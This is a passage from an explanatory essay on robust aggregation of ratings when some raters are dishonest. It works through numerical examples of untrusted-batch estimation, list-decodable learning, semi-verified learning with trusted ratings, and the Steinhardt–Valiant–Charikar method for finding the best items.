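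Measurements from machine learning suggest that screening out malicious participants can also exclude many honest ones. *FUSE* (2026) examines systems in which many participants train a shared model by sending in updates, some of them malicious. One existing screen, which rejects updates by their size, caught 61 to 69 percent of the malicious updates. It also rejected 22 to 36 percent of the honest updates from the participants whom the shared model served worst, and up to 92 percent under one attack. FUSE's own screen did better, catching at least 86 percent of the malicious updates and rejecting at most 10 percent of those honest ones. But it was designed for that setting, and a rating site would have to find its own way to tell unusual customers from fake ones. The covariance matrix shows only that a group of raters agree, and finding out why takes other evidence, such as receipts or the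 dates on which the accounts were opened.

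## How much does it help if each rater reports many times?

Repeated reports give the operator another kind of evidence. Suppose each buyer orders from the same seller 100 times and rates every delivery from one to five stars. Honest scores average 4.0 with a standard deviation of one star, and each buyer's scores are independent of one another. A tenth of the buyers work for a competitor and give one star every time.

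The mean of all the ratings falls by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 stars, the same as if every buyer had ordered only once. But the operator can average each buyer's ratings first. An honest buyer's average has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so nearly all honest averages lie between 3.7 and 4.3, while the dishonest ones are at 1.0. A single one-star rating might come from an honest buyer whose parcel arrived broken, but a hundred in a row almost certainly come from a dishonest buyer.

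The competitor would do better to keep its buyers' averages close to the honest range. A buyer who changes five 5s to 1s and otherwise reports truthfully lowers their own average by 0.2, or two standard deviations, which isn't unusual enough to prove dishonesty. But if a tenth of the buyers do this, the overall mean falls by only 0.02.

The operator can take the median of the buyers' averages without deciding who is lying. These averages roughly follow a bell curve, so the earlier limit of 0.14 standard deviations applies, and the competitor's buyers can move the median by at most about 0.014 stars, whatever they write.

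### Untrusted batches

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) introduced the general problem. Each rater supplies a batch of k independent observations of the same thing. A fraction ε of the raters are dishonest and can put anything in their batches after seeing the honest ones. The paper's example is a phone keyboard that learns which words people mean when they mistype. No one person types enough to train it, and some people might try to plant an embarrassing suggestion.

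If a share ε of raters is dishonest and each rater gives one rating, the unavoidable error is of order ε. If each rater gives k ratings, the error can fall to order ε/√k. At ε = 0.1 and k = 100, that is a drop from about 0.1 to about 0.01, leaving out constants. With the constants, the error falls from about 0.056 to about 0.007 for thumbs-up-or-down ratings with an honest approval rate near 50 percent.

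Collecting more reports from each rater reduces the shift, whereas recruiting more raters does not. As Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026) point out in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, the shift shrinks even though the proportion of false reports stays the same. Halving the shift takes four times as many reports from each rater.

### The smallest possible error

Qiao and Valiant also prove that no method can improve on ε/√k by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses reports with only two possible outcomes. Suppose the honest approval rate is either 49.65 or 50.35 percent, and each rater files 100 reports. An honest rater gives about 50 thumbs up, with a standard deviation of 5, so honest raters' totals have almost the same distribution at both rates.

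If the two rates differ by g, the total variation distance between their charts is at most g√(2k). Here g is ε/√(2k), or 0.0071, so the distance is at most ε. The dishonest raters can therefore fill in what each chart lacks, making the posted data identical in both cases. Any estimate from that data will miss one of the two rates by at least 0.0035, even with infinitely many raters.

With single reports, the distance between the charts equals the difference between the rates. Batches magnify it by a factor of order √k, which is why a given share of liars can hide only a much smaller difference. (Treating the totals as bell curves gives a sharper figure of 0.007 for the unavoidable error. That is also the worst case for the median of the raters' averages, apart from rounding, so on this problem the simple method is about as good as any.)

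### Honest raters who differ

Averaging each rater's reports reduces the effect of luck, but not of differences between raters. Suppose the divided hotel, with 52 percent fives and 48 percent ones, is erratic, so that every guest who stays 100 times has about 52 wonderful stays and 48 dreadful ones. The guests' averages then cluster around 3.08 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a dishonest tenth can move their median by only about 0.03. But if 52 percent of guests love every stay and the rest hate every stay, their averages are still fives and ones, and the dishonest tenth can move the median as far as before.

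Qiao and Valiant allow for such differences by letting each honest rater draw reports from their own distribution, as long as its total variation distance from the target distribution is at most η. (This η is unrelated to the deletion level η used for resilience.) The best possible error is then of order η + ε/√k. More reports from a rater give a better estimate of that rater's own approval rate, but they don't show how far that rate is from the target.

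The same two-outcome example shows why, with η set to 0.05. In the first case, every honest rater has an approval rate of 0.4965, but the target is 0.4465. In the second, every honest rater has a rate of 0.5035, but the target is 0.5535. The posted data are again identical in the two cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.0535 in one of them. Increasing k can remove only 0.0035 of that error.

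The two terms are equal when k = (ε/η)². With ε = 0.1, this means 100 reports from each rater if η = 0.01, but only four if η = 0.05. Beyond that, extra reports mostly measure the raters' own peculiarities more precisely.

This is the worst case, in which all the honest raters differ from the target in the same direction. It could happen if a seller gives regular customers better service than everyone else and only regulars have long histories. The result is better if the differences cancel out and the target is the average honest opinion. Suppose the buyers' personal averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 stars, on top of the one-star variation between deliveries. For ε = 0.1, the table gives the largest shift, in stars, that dishonest buyers can cause in the median of the buyers' averages.

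| Reports from each buyer | Honest buyers alike | Honest buyers differ by 0.3 stars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.042 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.042 |

The shift still stops shrinking, but at 0.14 times the spread of honest opinion instead of the full spread.

### A fast method for many outcomes

An operator may want to estimate several frequencies at once, such as the share of deliveries at each star level or how often each word follows a typo. Qiao and Valiant's main method estimates the honest frequency of every possible group of outcomes. This is easy for five star levels, which form 32 groups, but infeasible for a thousand words, which form 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Their proof also requires ε below 1/900.

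*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gave the first polynomial-time method to come close to the best possible accuracy with the optimal number of raters. Like the spectral filter, it deletes the raters who cause excess variance. The spectral filter needs the variance of honest raters as an input, but this method can calculate it from the reports. If on average a share r of an honest rater's reports falls in some group of outcomes, such as four or five stars, then the variance of that share across batches of k reports must be r(1 − r)/k.

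Suppose a tenth of buyers are dishonest. Honest buyers give four or five stars 80 percent of the time, and dishonest buyers do so 50 percent of the time. The overall share is 77 percent, so with k = 100 the predicted variance is 0.0018. The actual variance between buyers is 0.0098, more than five times as large. The dishonest buyers slightly change the average, and therefore the predicted variance, but they increase the actual variance much more.

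The method repeats the following steps:

1. Find a group of outcomes for which the actual and predicted variances differ by a lot. Checking every group would take too long, so an approximation finds one with at least 56 percent of the largest difference.
2. For that group, give each rater a score equal to the squared distance between their share and the median share. Raters close to the median score zero.
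3. Delete raters at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, until the total score is small. Each deletion removes a dishonest rater with probability at least 95 percent.
4. When no group shows a large difference, stop and pool the reports that remain.

Jain and Orlitsky prove that, for ε up to 0.4 and enough raters, the errors in the estimated frequencies of all the outcomes add up to at most 100ε√(log(1/ε)/k). The constant of 100 makes this guarantee weak in practice. At ε = 0.1, it improves on pooling all the reports only when each rater supplies nearly 6,000.

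The method did much better than that in Jain and Orlitsky's simulations, where they chose its settings with a small trial run. One set of tests had 200 outcomes, 80,000 honest raters and 1,000 reports from each, with dishonest shares up to 0.49. At lower shares the method was about as accurate as an oracle that knew which raters were dishonest, and its error grew roughly in proportion to ε. In other tests at ε = 0.4, its error stayed close to the oracle's and far below that of pooling. Jain and Orlitsky tried dishonest batches at various distances from the honest distribution and reported results for the most harmful, which were at a middle distance because farther batches were easy to detect and closer ones did little damage.

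All the data were synthetic, and the method's analysis assumed that honest raters are identical. Jain and Orlitsky state that the analysis extends to raters who differ, with an extra error of order η. But an operator would then have to raise the threshold for suspicious variance to avoid deleting honest raters with unusual tastes.

### Later extensions

Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, independently found a slower method that can use prior knowledge about the shape of the honest distribution, such as a demand curve estimated from customer groups that each supply too little data on their own. With that knowledge, the number of batches needed grows very slowly with the number of outcomes. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) gives a faster and simpler method for such problems. Jain and Orlitsky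 (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, extend the approach to continuous measurements, such as delivery times.

The fast methods still have the same extra factor of √(log(1/ε)) as the spectral filter. Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, prove that no efficient method in the statistical query class can avoid this factor in general. They also give a polynomial-time method that can be made private, so its output reveals little about any one person's batch.

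The extension most relevant to a star average is by Ng and colleagues, who estimate a single mean. Half the raters vote on its rough location. The method then takes the other half's averages, moves any that fall outside an interval around that location to its nearest edge, and averages the results. It needs no estimate of ε, and for bell-curve data its error is of order ε/√k, up to logarithmic factors. If the operator knows only that the variance is limited, the best possible error rises to about √(ε/k), or 0.03 instead of 0.01 at ε = 0.1 and k = 100. Star ratings avoid this increase because they can't take extreme values.

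When raters file different numbers of reports, Ng and colleagues sort them into groups with similar numbers and find that, up to logarithmic factors, the most informative group alone determines the best possible accuracy. Suppose 10,000 buyers have ordered once and 500 have ordered 400 times. The 500 regulars have filed 200,000 reports, and if a tenth of them are dishonest, they can move the median of the regulars' averages by only about 0.007 stars, so the operator loses little accuracy by ignoring the occasional buyers. But this assumes that regular buyers are no more likely to be dishonest than occasional ones.

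An honest rater's batch may also contain false reports, for instance if someone briefly takes over the account. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches* (Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, 2026) studies data with many coordinates and limited variance, where an attacker alters a share α of each honest batch. The error is of order √α, and collecting more reports doesn't reduce it. The damage is smaller on a 1-to-5 star scale, where altering one report in a hundred moves a rater's average by at most 0.04 stars.

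### Which ratings fit the model

Most review sites can't benefit from repeated reports because each guest reviews a hotel only once, so k = 1 and ε/√k equals ε. A guest who has reviewed 100 hotels has supplied one report about each, so the operator has to look for patterns across hotels instead.

The model suits wholesale buyers who order from the same supplier every week or programs that test an online service every hour. The blockchain reviewer who rated one AI agent 1,181 times gets 1,181 votes under a plain mean but only one under a median of the reviewers' averages.

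Even then, the reports have to be independent. If one late parcel makes a buyer rate the seller lower for a year, the buyer's next fifty ratings contain much less information than fifty separate judgements. Suppose any two of a buyer's ratings have a correlation of 0.1. The average of 100 such ratings varies as much as the average of about nine independent ones, and adding more ratings can never make it as precise as the average of more than ten. Changes over time cause a similar problem. A seller who has recently started cheating will still have excellent scores from honest buyers whose orders are mostly old.

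A long fake history does no extra harm in itself, because the bound already allows dishonest raters to write anything in all k reports. But long histories can be rare among honest raters, which makes it easier for fake ones to reach a large share. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 honest buyers, of whom only 50 have ordered from a certain seller 100 times. If the seller creates 50 accounts with 100 orders each, they make up about 0.5 percent of all buyers but half of those with long histories, and at that share no method can guarantee a useful answer. Those 5,000 orders would be expensive for a competitor, but a seller who buys from itself loses only the marketplace's fees.

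## What can be learned when honest raters are a minority?

When half or more of the raters are dishonest, no aggregate can guarantee one accurate score. It may still be possible to produce a short list of scores with a guarantee that at least one is accurate. Balcan, Blum and Vempala (2008), in *A Discriminative Framework for Clustering via Similarity Functions*, introduced this idea for sorting objects into groups. In one example, a program must sort documents on baseball, football, theoretical computer science and AI into three topics. It could merge the two sports or the two computing subjects, and the similarities between the documents fit both answers equally well. The program can return both answers and let the user choose.

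Charikar and colleagues applied *list-decodable learning* to data that is mostly false. The operator supplies the posted ratings and a lower limit on the honest share α. The method returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is within a tolerance τ of the truth. It assumes nothing about the dishonest ratings.

The list needs about 1/α answers. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 raters are honest, so α = 0.2. The 8,000 dishonest raters can form four groups of 2,000, each imitating an honest crowd with a different opinion. The operator then sees five equally large crowds, any of which could be the honest one. A list that omits one crowd's opinion fails if that crowd is honest. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) notes that a list of order 1/α is also long enough.

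### Two coalitions and an honest minority

Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 raters are honest and everyone scores the same 100 items. Scores are given as differences from each item's honest mean, and honest scores have a standard deviation of one star, as in the earlier coalition example. The other raters form two coalitions of 3,500 that copy this spread. Coalition A adds one star to every item. Coalition B adds one star to items 1 to 50 and subtracts one star from items 51 to 100.

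The plain mean is 0.7 stars too high on each of the first 50 items. It is right on the other 50 only because the coalitions cancel out there. The mean's total error is 0.7 × √50 = 4.95, compared with 5.05 for the median of each item.

Now add up each rater's scores for the first 50 items and divide by √50, then do the same for the last 50. Each rater becomes a point on a plane. The honest raters are centred on (0, 0), coalition A on (7.1, 7.1) and coalition B on (7.1, −7.1), and each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The centres are at least 10 apart, so a line halfway between two groups is at least five standard deviations from each centre, and almost nobody falls on the wrong side. (The operator can find this plane from the two directions of greatest variance in the covariance matrix.)

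Averaging each group separately gives three lists of 100 scores. The list from the honest raters has only random error, about √(100/3,000) = 0.18 in total, or 0.02 stars per item. But the operator can't tell which list that is, and picking the largest group would select a coalition, since both coalitions are larger than the honest group.

Coalition A could avoid separation by adding only 0.2 stars to each item. Its centre would then be 2 from the honest centre, and the two groups would overlap heavily. If the operator treated them as one group of 6,500, its mean would be off by 2 × 3,500/6,500 = 1.08 in total, or 0.11 stars per item. Charikar and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms. False ratings that blend in can move an answer only a little, because those that pull it far from the truth look different enough to separate.

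### Why a short list is enough

Charikar and colleagues give a simple proof that uses an exhaustive search. In the earlier example with 10,000 raters and α = 0.2, a group of 2,000 raters is *stable* if every subgroup of at least 200 has a mean within some distance ρ of the whole group's mean. This is resilience with a very high deletion level, because up to 90 percent of the group can be removed.

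The search picks any stable group and adds its mean to the list. It then does the same with another stable group that shares at most 200 raters with each group already chosen, and repeats this until no such group remains. Seven such groups can fit, but eight cannot, because they would contain at least 8 × 2,000 − 28 × 200 = 10,400 different raters, more than the site has. In general, the list has at most 2/α entries.

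Suppose the honest raters are stable. When the search ends, either they are one of the chosen groups or they share more than 200 raters with one, because otherwise the search could have added them. The mean of those shared raters is within ρ of both the honest mean and the chosen group's mean, so one entry on the list is within 2ρ of the honest mean.

The earlier bound on deletion gives the size of ρ. If σ is the largest standard deviation of honest scores in any direction, the mean of any share α/2 of the group is at most σ√(2/α − 1) from the group's mean. The error is at most twice that, which is 6σ at α = 0.2 and of order σ/√α in general. These constants are loose. For the two coalitions, with α = 0.3, the bound is 4.8, slightly below the plain mean's error of 4.95, although separating the groups left an error of 0.18.

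### An algorithm that avoids the exhaustive search

The exhaustive search takes exponential time. Charikar and colleagues' main algorithm runs in polynomial time:

1. Give each rater a separate estimate of the honest scores. Fit each estimate to that rater's own scores, but add a penalty for the size of the smallest ellipse that contains all the estimates.
2. For each rater, check whether an average of at least αn/2 raters' estimates would fit that rater's scores almost as well. If it would not, give the rater less weight. Return to step 1 until the ellipse is small.
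3. Divide the estimates into clusters and repeat the first two steps within each cluster, halving the search region every round.
4. When the region is small enough, return one answer for each separate cluster that contains nearly a share α of the raters.

Because each rater has a separate estimate, dishonest raters can affect the honest estimates only by changing the shape of the ellipse. To stretch it far, they need estimates that few other raters support, and step 2 reduces the weight of such raters. Step 3 could split the honest raters into two groups, so the algorithm tries many random divisions and keeps estimates that are roughly the same in at least half of them.

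The final clusters don't overlap, so there are only about 1/α of them. If there are at least d/α raters for d items, one answer on the list has a total error of order σ√(log(2/α)/α). The list can shrink to a single answer once α reaches 0.51.

### The best possible accuracy

*List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* (Cherapanamjeri, Mohanty and Yau, 2020) removed the logarithm and reached an error of order σ/√α with a list of length of order 1/α. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart had already shown that if honest ratings are assumed only to have bounded variance, no method whose list length depends only on α can improve on this error by more than a constant factor.

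An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose each rater gives five stars to about a fifth of 100 cafés, chosen at random, and three stars to the rest. For any café, about 20 percent of raters gave it five stars, and they could be the honest ones. There are therefore 100 possible honest crowds, each with a mean of 5 for its own café and 3.4 for the others. A list with five entries can't be close to all of them. Reporting 3.4 for every café is nearly optimal, and it is 1.6 away from each crowd's mean. The standard deviation is 0.8, so σ/√α is about 1.8.

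Extreme scores like these are rarer under stronger assumptions, which allow a smaller error. The table leaves out constants.

| Assumption about honest raters | Best error with a short list | α = 0.2 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited variance | σ/√α | 2.2σ | 10σ |
| Limited fourth moments | σ/α^(1/4) | 1.5σ | 3.2σ |
| Bell curve | σ√(log(1/α)) | 1.3σ | 2.1σ |

The difficulty in reaching the bottom row is computational. The spectral filter measures each rater's distance from the median, but when most raters are dishonest, the median may lie inside a coalition. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart therefore use a *multifilter*. When scores in some direction form several clumps, it returns several overlapping groups of raters, at least one of which is cleaner than before. It also uses products of up to k scores, because a small group far from the rest affects these more than it affects the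 variance. For bell-curve data the error is then about α^(−1/(2k)), but the running time grows roughly like (d/α)^k. They prove that statistical query algorithms, the broad class mentioned earlier, face much the same trade-off. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) extends efficient methods with near-optimal guarantees to every distribution whose extreme values are about as rare as a bell curve's.

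When the operator assumes only that honest ratings have limited variance, computing time is no longer a major obstacle. Suppose a site has n = 1 million raters, d = 100 items and an honest share α of 1 percent. Ignoring constants and logarithms, *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020) gives an algorithm that takes n²d/α² steps, or 10¹⁸. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) reduces this to nd/α, or 10¹⁰. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, get close to nd, or 10⁸, but their algorithm's error is larger than the optimum by a factor of log(1/α).

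### Longer lists

All these results are for short lists. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked whether a longer list could contain a more accurate answer. Earlier proofs could not answer this because they show only that some listed group includes a few honest raters, who may be unrepresentative.

Their proof counts the possible honest means directly. Suppose several bell-curve crowds could each be the honest one, and assign every point to the nearest of their centres. If the centres are far apart, at least half of each crowd lies in its own region, so each region contains at least a share α/2 of all ratings and there can be at most 2/α regions. When the centres are closer together, less of each crowd lies in its own region. Chen and colleagues show that the regions still fill up eventually. For bell-curve data with variance 1, a list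 of about

exp(C log²(1/α)/τ²)

entries is enough for any tolerance τ up to order √(log(1/α)), where C is a constant. They also prove that no method can do better, apart from the value of C.

The list's length does not depend on the number of items, but it grows very quickly as τ shrinks. With α = 0.25 and C set to 1 for illustration, the list needs about 7 entries at τ = 1, about 2,200 at τ = 0.5 and about 10⁸³ at τ = 0.1. Nobody could choose from the longer lists by reading them, so they are useful only if the operator has another way to choose, such as a few trusted ratings.

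### One item or many

For a single item, even a short list may be worthless. With α = 0.2, an operator could publish 1.4, 2.2, 3.0, 3.8 and 4.6 stars without reading any ratings. Every score from one to five is within 0.4 of one of these, so the guarantee would hold, but readers would learn nothing about the item. The σ/√α bound doesn't help either, because it allows an error of 2.2 stars when the standard deviation is one star.

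Guessing that well on all 100 items at once would take 5¹⁰⁰ lists of scores, a 70-digit number. A list-decoding method needs only about five lists, with a total error of order 2.2, or 0.22 stars per item if the error is evenly spread. It needs so few because raters score many items, and their scores show which raters belong together. As with the spectral filter, though, a coalition can put all of the error on one café, where 2.2 stars is more than half the scale.

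Most raters score only some of the items, so it may be more practical to estimate a rule that predicts ratings from an item's features, such as price and location. Das, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches*, do this for linear rules when only a share α of raters is honest. If each honest rater supplies a batch of at least about 1/α ratings, up to logarithmic factors, their method returns a list of on the order of 1/α² rules, one of which is close to the honest rule. They cite evidence that there may be no polynomial-time method when each rater supplies only one rating. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) examines whether smaller batches or smaller errors are possible, and gives film ratings as a standard example.

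### Honest raters who disagree

So far the honest raters have formed a single group. Suppose instead that 30 percent of a site's raters are honest diners who like quiet restaurants, 30 percent are honest diners who like lively ones, and 40 percent are a coalition. With α set to 0.3, the method has to list all three groups' opinions because, as Diakonikolas and colleagues explain, any sufficiently large group could be the true one. No one can tell from the ratings alone which two opinions are sincere.

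The list may not include the average of all honest diners. If the two camps are one star apart on each of 100 restaurants, the Euclidean distance between their means is 10, and the overall honest mean is 5 from each. The operator could set α to 0.6 and treat all honest diners as one group, but that group has a standard deviation of 5.1 in the direction that separates the camps. The error bound σ/√α is then 6.6, so an entry at one camp's mean, 5 from the overall mean, would satisfy it.

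Small camps are harder to protect. A camp with 5 percent of the raters is not guaranteed an entry in the list when α = 0.3. The operator can lower α to 0.05, because Charikar and colleagues' algorithm works for any value at or below the camp's true share. But the list may then need about 20 entries, and a coalition with 40 percent of the raters can split into eight groups that each get an entry. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024) concludes that a list covering every real group must be longer than the number of real groups. Its method keeps the number of extra entries small, and its guarantees are strongest when the real groups are far apart.

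A coalition can also place a fake group next to a real one. The method must either merge them, which slightly shifts the real group's entry, or risk splitting the real group in two. Charikar and colleagues think this is probably unavoidable.

### Whether to show several scores

The best argument for publishing several sets of scores is that readers may know something the operator does not. Balcan and colleagues imagined a user or an expert choosing from the list. A diner who has eaten at ten of the restaurants can see which set of scores matches those meals and use it for the other ninety. Having several sets is useful even when no raters are dishonest, because someone who wants a quiet dinner is better served by scores from the camp that prefers quiet than by an average of both camps.

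But publishing the list also guarantees publicity to any coalition with a share α of the raters. In the example with coalitions A and B, two of the three published lists would be false, and a seller could advertise whichever was most flattering. Readers may not be able to recognise the false lists, because a ring that scores 99 restaurants honestly and promotes only the hundredth will pass any test based on the other 99. And some decisions, such as whether to remove a seller, require a single answer.

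Publishing several scores therefore makes sense where readers have different tastes and enough experience to choose between them. Elsewhere, the operator can compute the list privately and look for items on which all entries agree. Suppose one entry is within 0.2 stars of the honest mean on every item. If every entry puts a restaurant between 4.1 and 4.3 stars, its honest mean is between 3.9 and 4.5, even if the operator doesn't know which entry is accurate. The operator can publish a single score for that restaurant and withhold scores where the entries conflict. However, a coalition with a share α of the raters could then block any score it chose by disagreeing with it.

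## How many trusted ratings does it take to pick out the honest minority?

If the operator has a few ratings it can rely on, it can narrow a short list of possible answers by discarding the answers that contradict those ratings. Charikar and colleagues call this *semi-verified learning*. The operator has a large set of posted ratings, of which a share α is honest, but it doesn't know which ones. It also has a much smaller set of trusted ratings, such as inspectors' reports, that are certain to reflect honest opinion.

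Suppose α = 0.2 and a list-decoding method has returned five sets of yes-or-no verdicts on a site's cafés, one of them correct. An inspector visits cafés at random. If every false set is wrong about at least half of the cafés, each visit exposes it with probability at least 1/2. After nine visits, the chance that any of the four false sets has matched all the inspector's verdicts is at most 4/2⁹, or 0.8 percent. With 1,000 sets, 17 visits give the same confidence. In general, choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m trusted ratings, provided the false candidates are wrong often enough. A set that is wrong about only one café in 100 has a 91 percent chance of matching the inspector on all nine visits.

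Charikar and colleagues point out that, conversely, a method that relies on trusted ratings can be used to produce a list of candidate answers without any. If the method works with three trusted ratings, an operator who has none can draw three posted ratings at random and run the method as if they were trusted. With α = 0.2, all three are honest in about one draw in 125, so repeating this a few hundred times produces a list of answers that probably includes a good one.

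### When untrusted ratings add little

Adding the posted ratings to the trusted ones may not improve the estimate for a single item. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, consider data in which each rating has its own known probability of being false. If scores have fixed limits, the best method, up to a constant factor, is to choose a cutoff, discard every rating whose probability of being false is above it, and average the rest. It follows that trusted ratings alone are as accurate as using the whole pool once there are about 1/ε² of them, which is 100 when ε = 0.1 and two when ε = 0.8.

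Letting the operator choose which posted ratings to verify doesn't help with a single item either. Black and Ye (2025) prove in *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* that estimating one approval rate to within τ takes on the order of 1/(ατ²) checks. Checking ratings at random and averaging the honest ones takes the same order of checks. With α = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, that is on the order of 500.

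Untrusted data start to reduce the number of checks needed when there is more to learn. Black and Ye, for example, consider how to test whether honest data are spread evenly over n possible outcomes. If every data point used is checked, the test takes about √n/(ατ²) checks. With enough unchecked data as well, it takes close to 1/(ατ²), whatever n is. For a million outcomes, that cuts the number of checks roughly a thousandfold.

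The same is true of scores for many items. For bell-curve data, Chen and colleagues combine their long lists with about (log L)/τ² trusted raters who each score every item, where L is the length of the list and τ is the total error. Averaging the trusted raters alone would take d/τ² of them for d items. With 100 items, α = 0.25, a total error of 1 and the unknown constants set to 1, the list reduces the number of trusted raters needed from 100 to about two. At a total error of 0.1, it would take 19,200 trusted raters with the list and 10,000 without it, so the list doesn't help. The guarantee also holds only if the number of untrusted raters is exponential in L, which rules out small errors in practice.

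### Finding the best items

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies a manager who wants the best items in a large collection but has time to judge only a few. For example, there might be 1,000 cafés, of which 100 are good (β = 0.1), and 1,000 raters, of whom 200 are honest (α = 0.2). The manager wants to pick 100 cafés whose average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most τ below that of the 100 best.

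The manager can't do this without judging some cafés in person, because a ring may copy the honest raters' behaviour exactly but with the names of the cafés shuffled. The algorithm therefore uses both kinds of rating:

1. Assign cafés to raters at random, about k to each. Cancel assignments where necessary, so that no rater has more than 2k cafés and no café has more than 2k raters.
2. From the ratings that come in, estimate which 100 cafés each rater would put at the top. The result is a table with a row for each rater and a column for each café.
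3. Have the manager rate some random cafés, and keep the 200 rows that fit those ratings best.
4. Average the 200 rows and round the result to a list of 100 cafés.

Random assignment prevents a ring from concentrating its ratings on the cafés it wants to promote. The limits in step 1 keep any one rater or café from adding too much random noise to the table.

Step 2 is difficult because two raters have usually scored different cafés. If each scores 100 out of a million at random, they have a café in common only about 1 percent of the time, so raters usually can't be compared directly. But honest raters would put nearly the same cafés at the top, so their 200 rows of the finished table should be almost identical. The algorithm searches for a table made of a few such repeated patterns, an idea from matrix completion, the problem of filling in a mostly empty table.

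It measures the number and size of the patterns by the *nuclear norm*, which is the sum of the table's singular values. Each singular value is the strength of one of the separate patterns that add up to the table. A table that is zero except for an a × b block of ones has a nuclear norm of √(ab). The honest block is 200 × 100, so its nuclear norm is about 141.

Let A(i, j) be rater i's score for café j, or 0 if there is none. The program chooses a number M(i, j) between 0 and 1 for every rater and café, to make the sum of all the products A(i, j) × M(i, j) as large as possible under two limits:

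- Each row of M adds up to at most βm, where m is the number of cafés. Here that is 100.
- The nuclear norm of M is at most (2/(ατ))√(αβnm), where n is the number of raters.

The limit on the nuclear norm leaves little room for each row to have its own pattern, so the program tends to fill a row with a pattern that many other raters' scores support. Without the limit, each row would just mark the cafés that its rater had scored.

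That limit has to leave room for 1/α blocks, or five in this case, because the ring can post four shuffled copies of the honest pattern. The extra factor of 2/τ comes from the proof, and Steinhardt and colleagues don't know whether it is necessary. Dishonest raters can affect honest rows only through the nuclear norm limit, because the other limits apply to each row separately. The main step of the proof shows that the ring can make the honest rows only slightly worse by using up part of this limit.

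### Why each row needs a cap

The cap of 100 cafés per row prevents spammers from taking over the table. Suppose the manager removed the cap and instead asked for every café with a score above 1/2, so that marking a top score adds 1/2 to the total and marking a bottom score subtracts 1/2. For simplicity, assume every rater scores every café. Sixty spammers choose 500 cafés at random and give those the top score and the rest the bottom score.

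Marking the spammers' block adds 60 × 500/2 = 15,000 to the total and uses up √30,000 ≈ 173 units of the nuclear norm, a gain of 87 per unit. Marking the honest block adds only 200 × 100/2 = 10,000 and uses up 141 units, a gain of 71 per unit. So the program would fit the 60 spammers before the 200 honest raters, and the ring has enough members for 13 groups of that size.

The cap limits each spammer's row to 100 marked cafés. This shrinks the spammers' block to 60 × 100, less than a third the size of the honest block, so the honest block now gives the better return.

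### Using the manager's ratings

Suppose the manager visits 250 random cafés, of which about 25 are good, and gives the good ones 1 and the others 0. Each row's score is the sum of the manager's ratings for the cafés marked in that row. An honest row scores about 25, while a row whose choices have nothing to do with quality scores about 2.5. Some dishonest rows may still be among the best 200, but only if the manager likes their choices about as much as those in the honest rows.

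The manager doesn't have to make more visits as the number of raters grows. With more raters, more rows score well by luck, but the algorithm averages a share α of all the rows, and that many are very unlikely to score well by luck at once.

The averaged row may contain fractions. Suppose four cafés have the values 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. The algorithm gives each café a segment as long as its value and lays the segments end to end on a line of length 2. It then picks a random starting point between 0 and 1 and selects the café at that point and at every whole step after it. If the starting point is 0.6, it selects the second café at 0.6 and the third at 1.6. Each café's chance of selection equals its value, and the list never exceeds its length limit. The manager tests the list against a second set of ratings and draws again if the list does noticeably worse than the averaged row.

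### The workload

Leaving out constants and logarithms, each rater has to score 1/(βα³τ⁴) items and the manager 1/(βτ²). Neither number grows with the size of the collection if there are as many raters as items. With ten times as many items as raters, each rater has to score ten times as many, since somebody has to look at every item. Halving α multiplies a rater's work by eight, and halving τ multiplies it by sixteen. The table uses β = 0.1 and τ = 0.2.

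| Honest share α | Ratings per rater, proved | Ratings per rater, hoped for | Ratings by the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 98,000 | 230 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 781,000 | 400 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 6.25 million | 580 | 250 |

The proved figures are far too large for a site with 1,000 cafés, where nobody can rate more than 1,000, but they do prove that the work needn't grow with the number of cafés. The hoped-for column uses log(1/α)/(min(α, β)τ²), which Steinhardt and colleagues suggest by loose analogy with results on finding communities in networks, so it isn't reliable yet. The manager's workload is already close to the minimum, because any method needs at least about 1/(βτ²) ratings when α is at most β.

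Honest raters may be harsher or more lenient than the manager, as long as they rank items in roughly the same order. They can also be unreliable. If they match the manager's yes-or-no verdict only 60 percent of the time, the error bound is 6τ, compared with 2τ if their average ratings equal the manager's.

However, the guarantee covers only the average quality of the list. An average shortfall of 0.2 across 100 cafés could mean 80 perfect choices and 20 worthless ones, so a ring promoting only a few cafés may well succeed.

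### A few ratings each from very many reviewers

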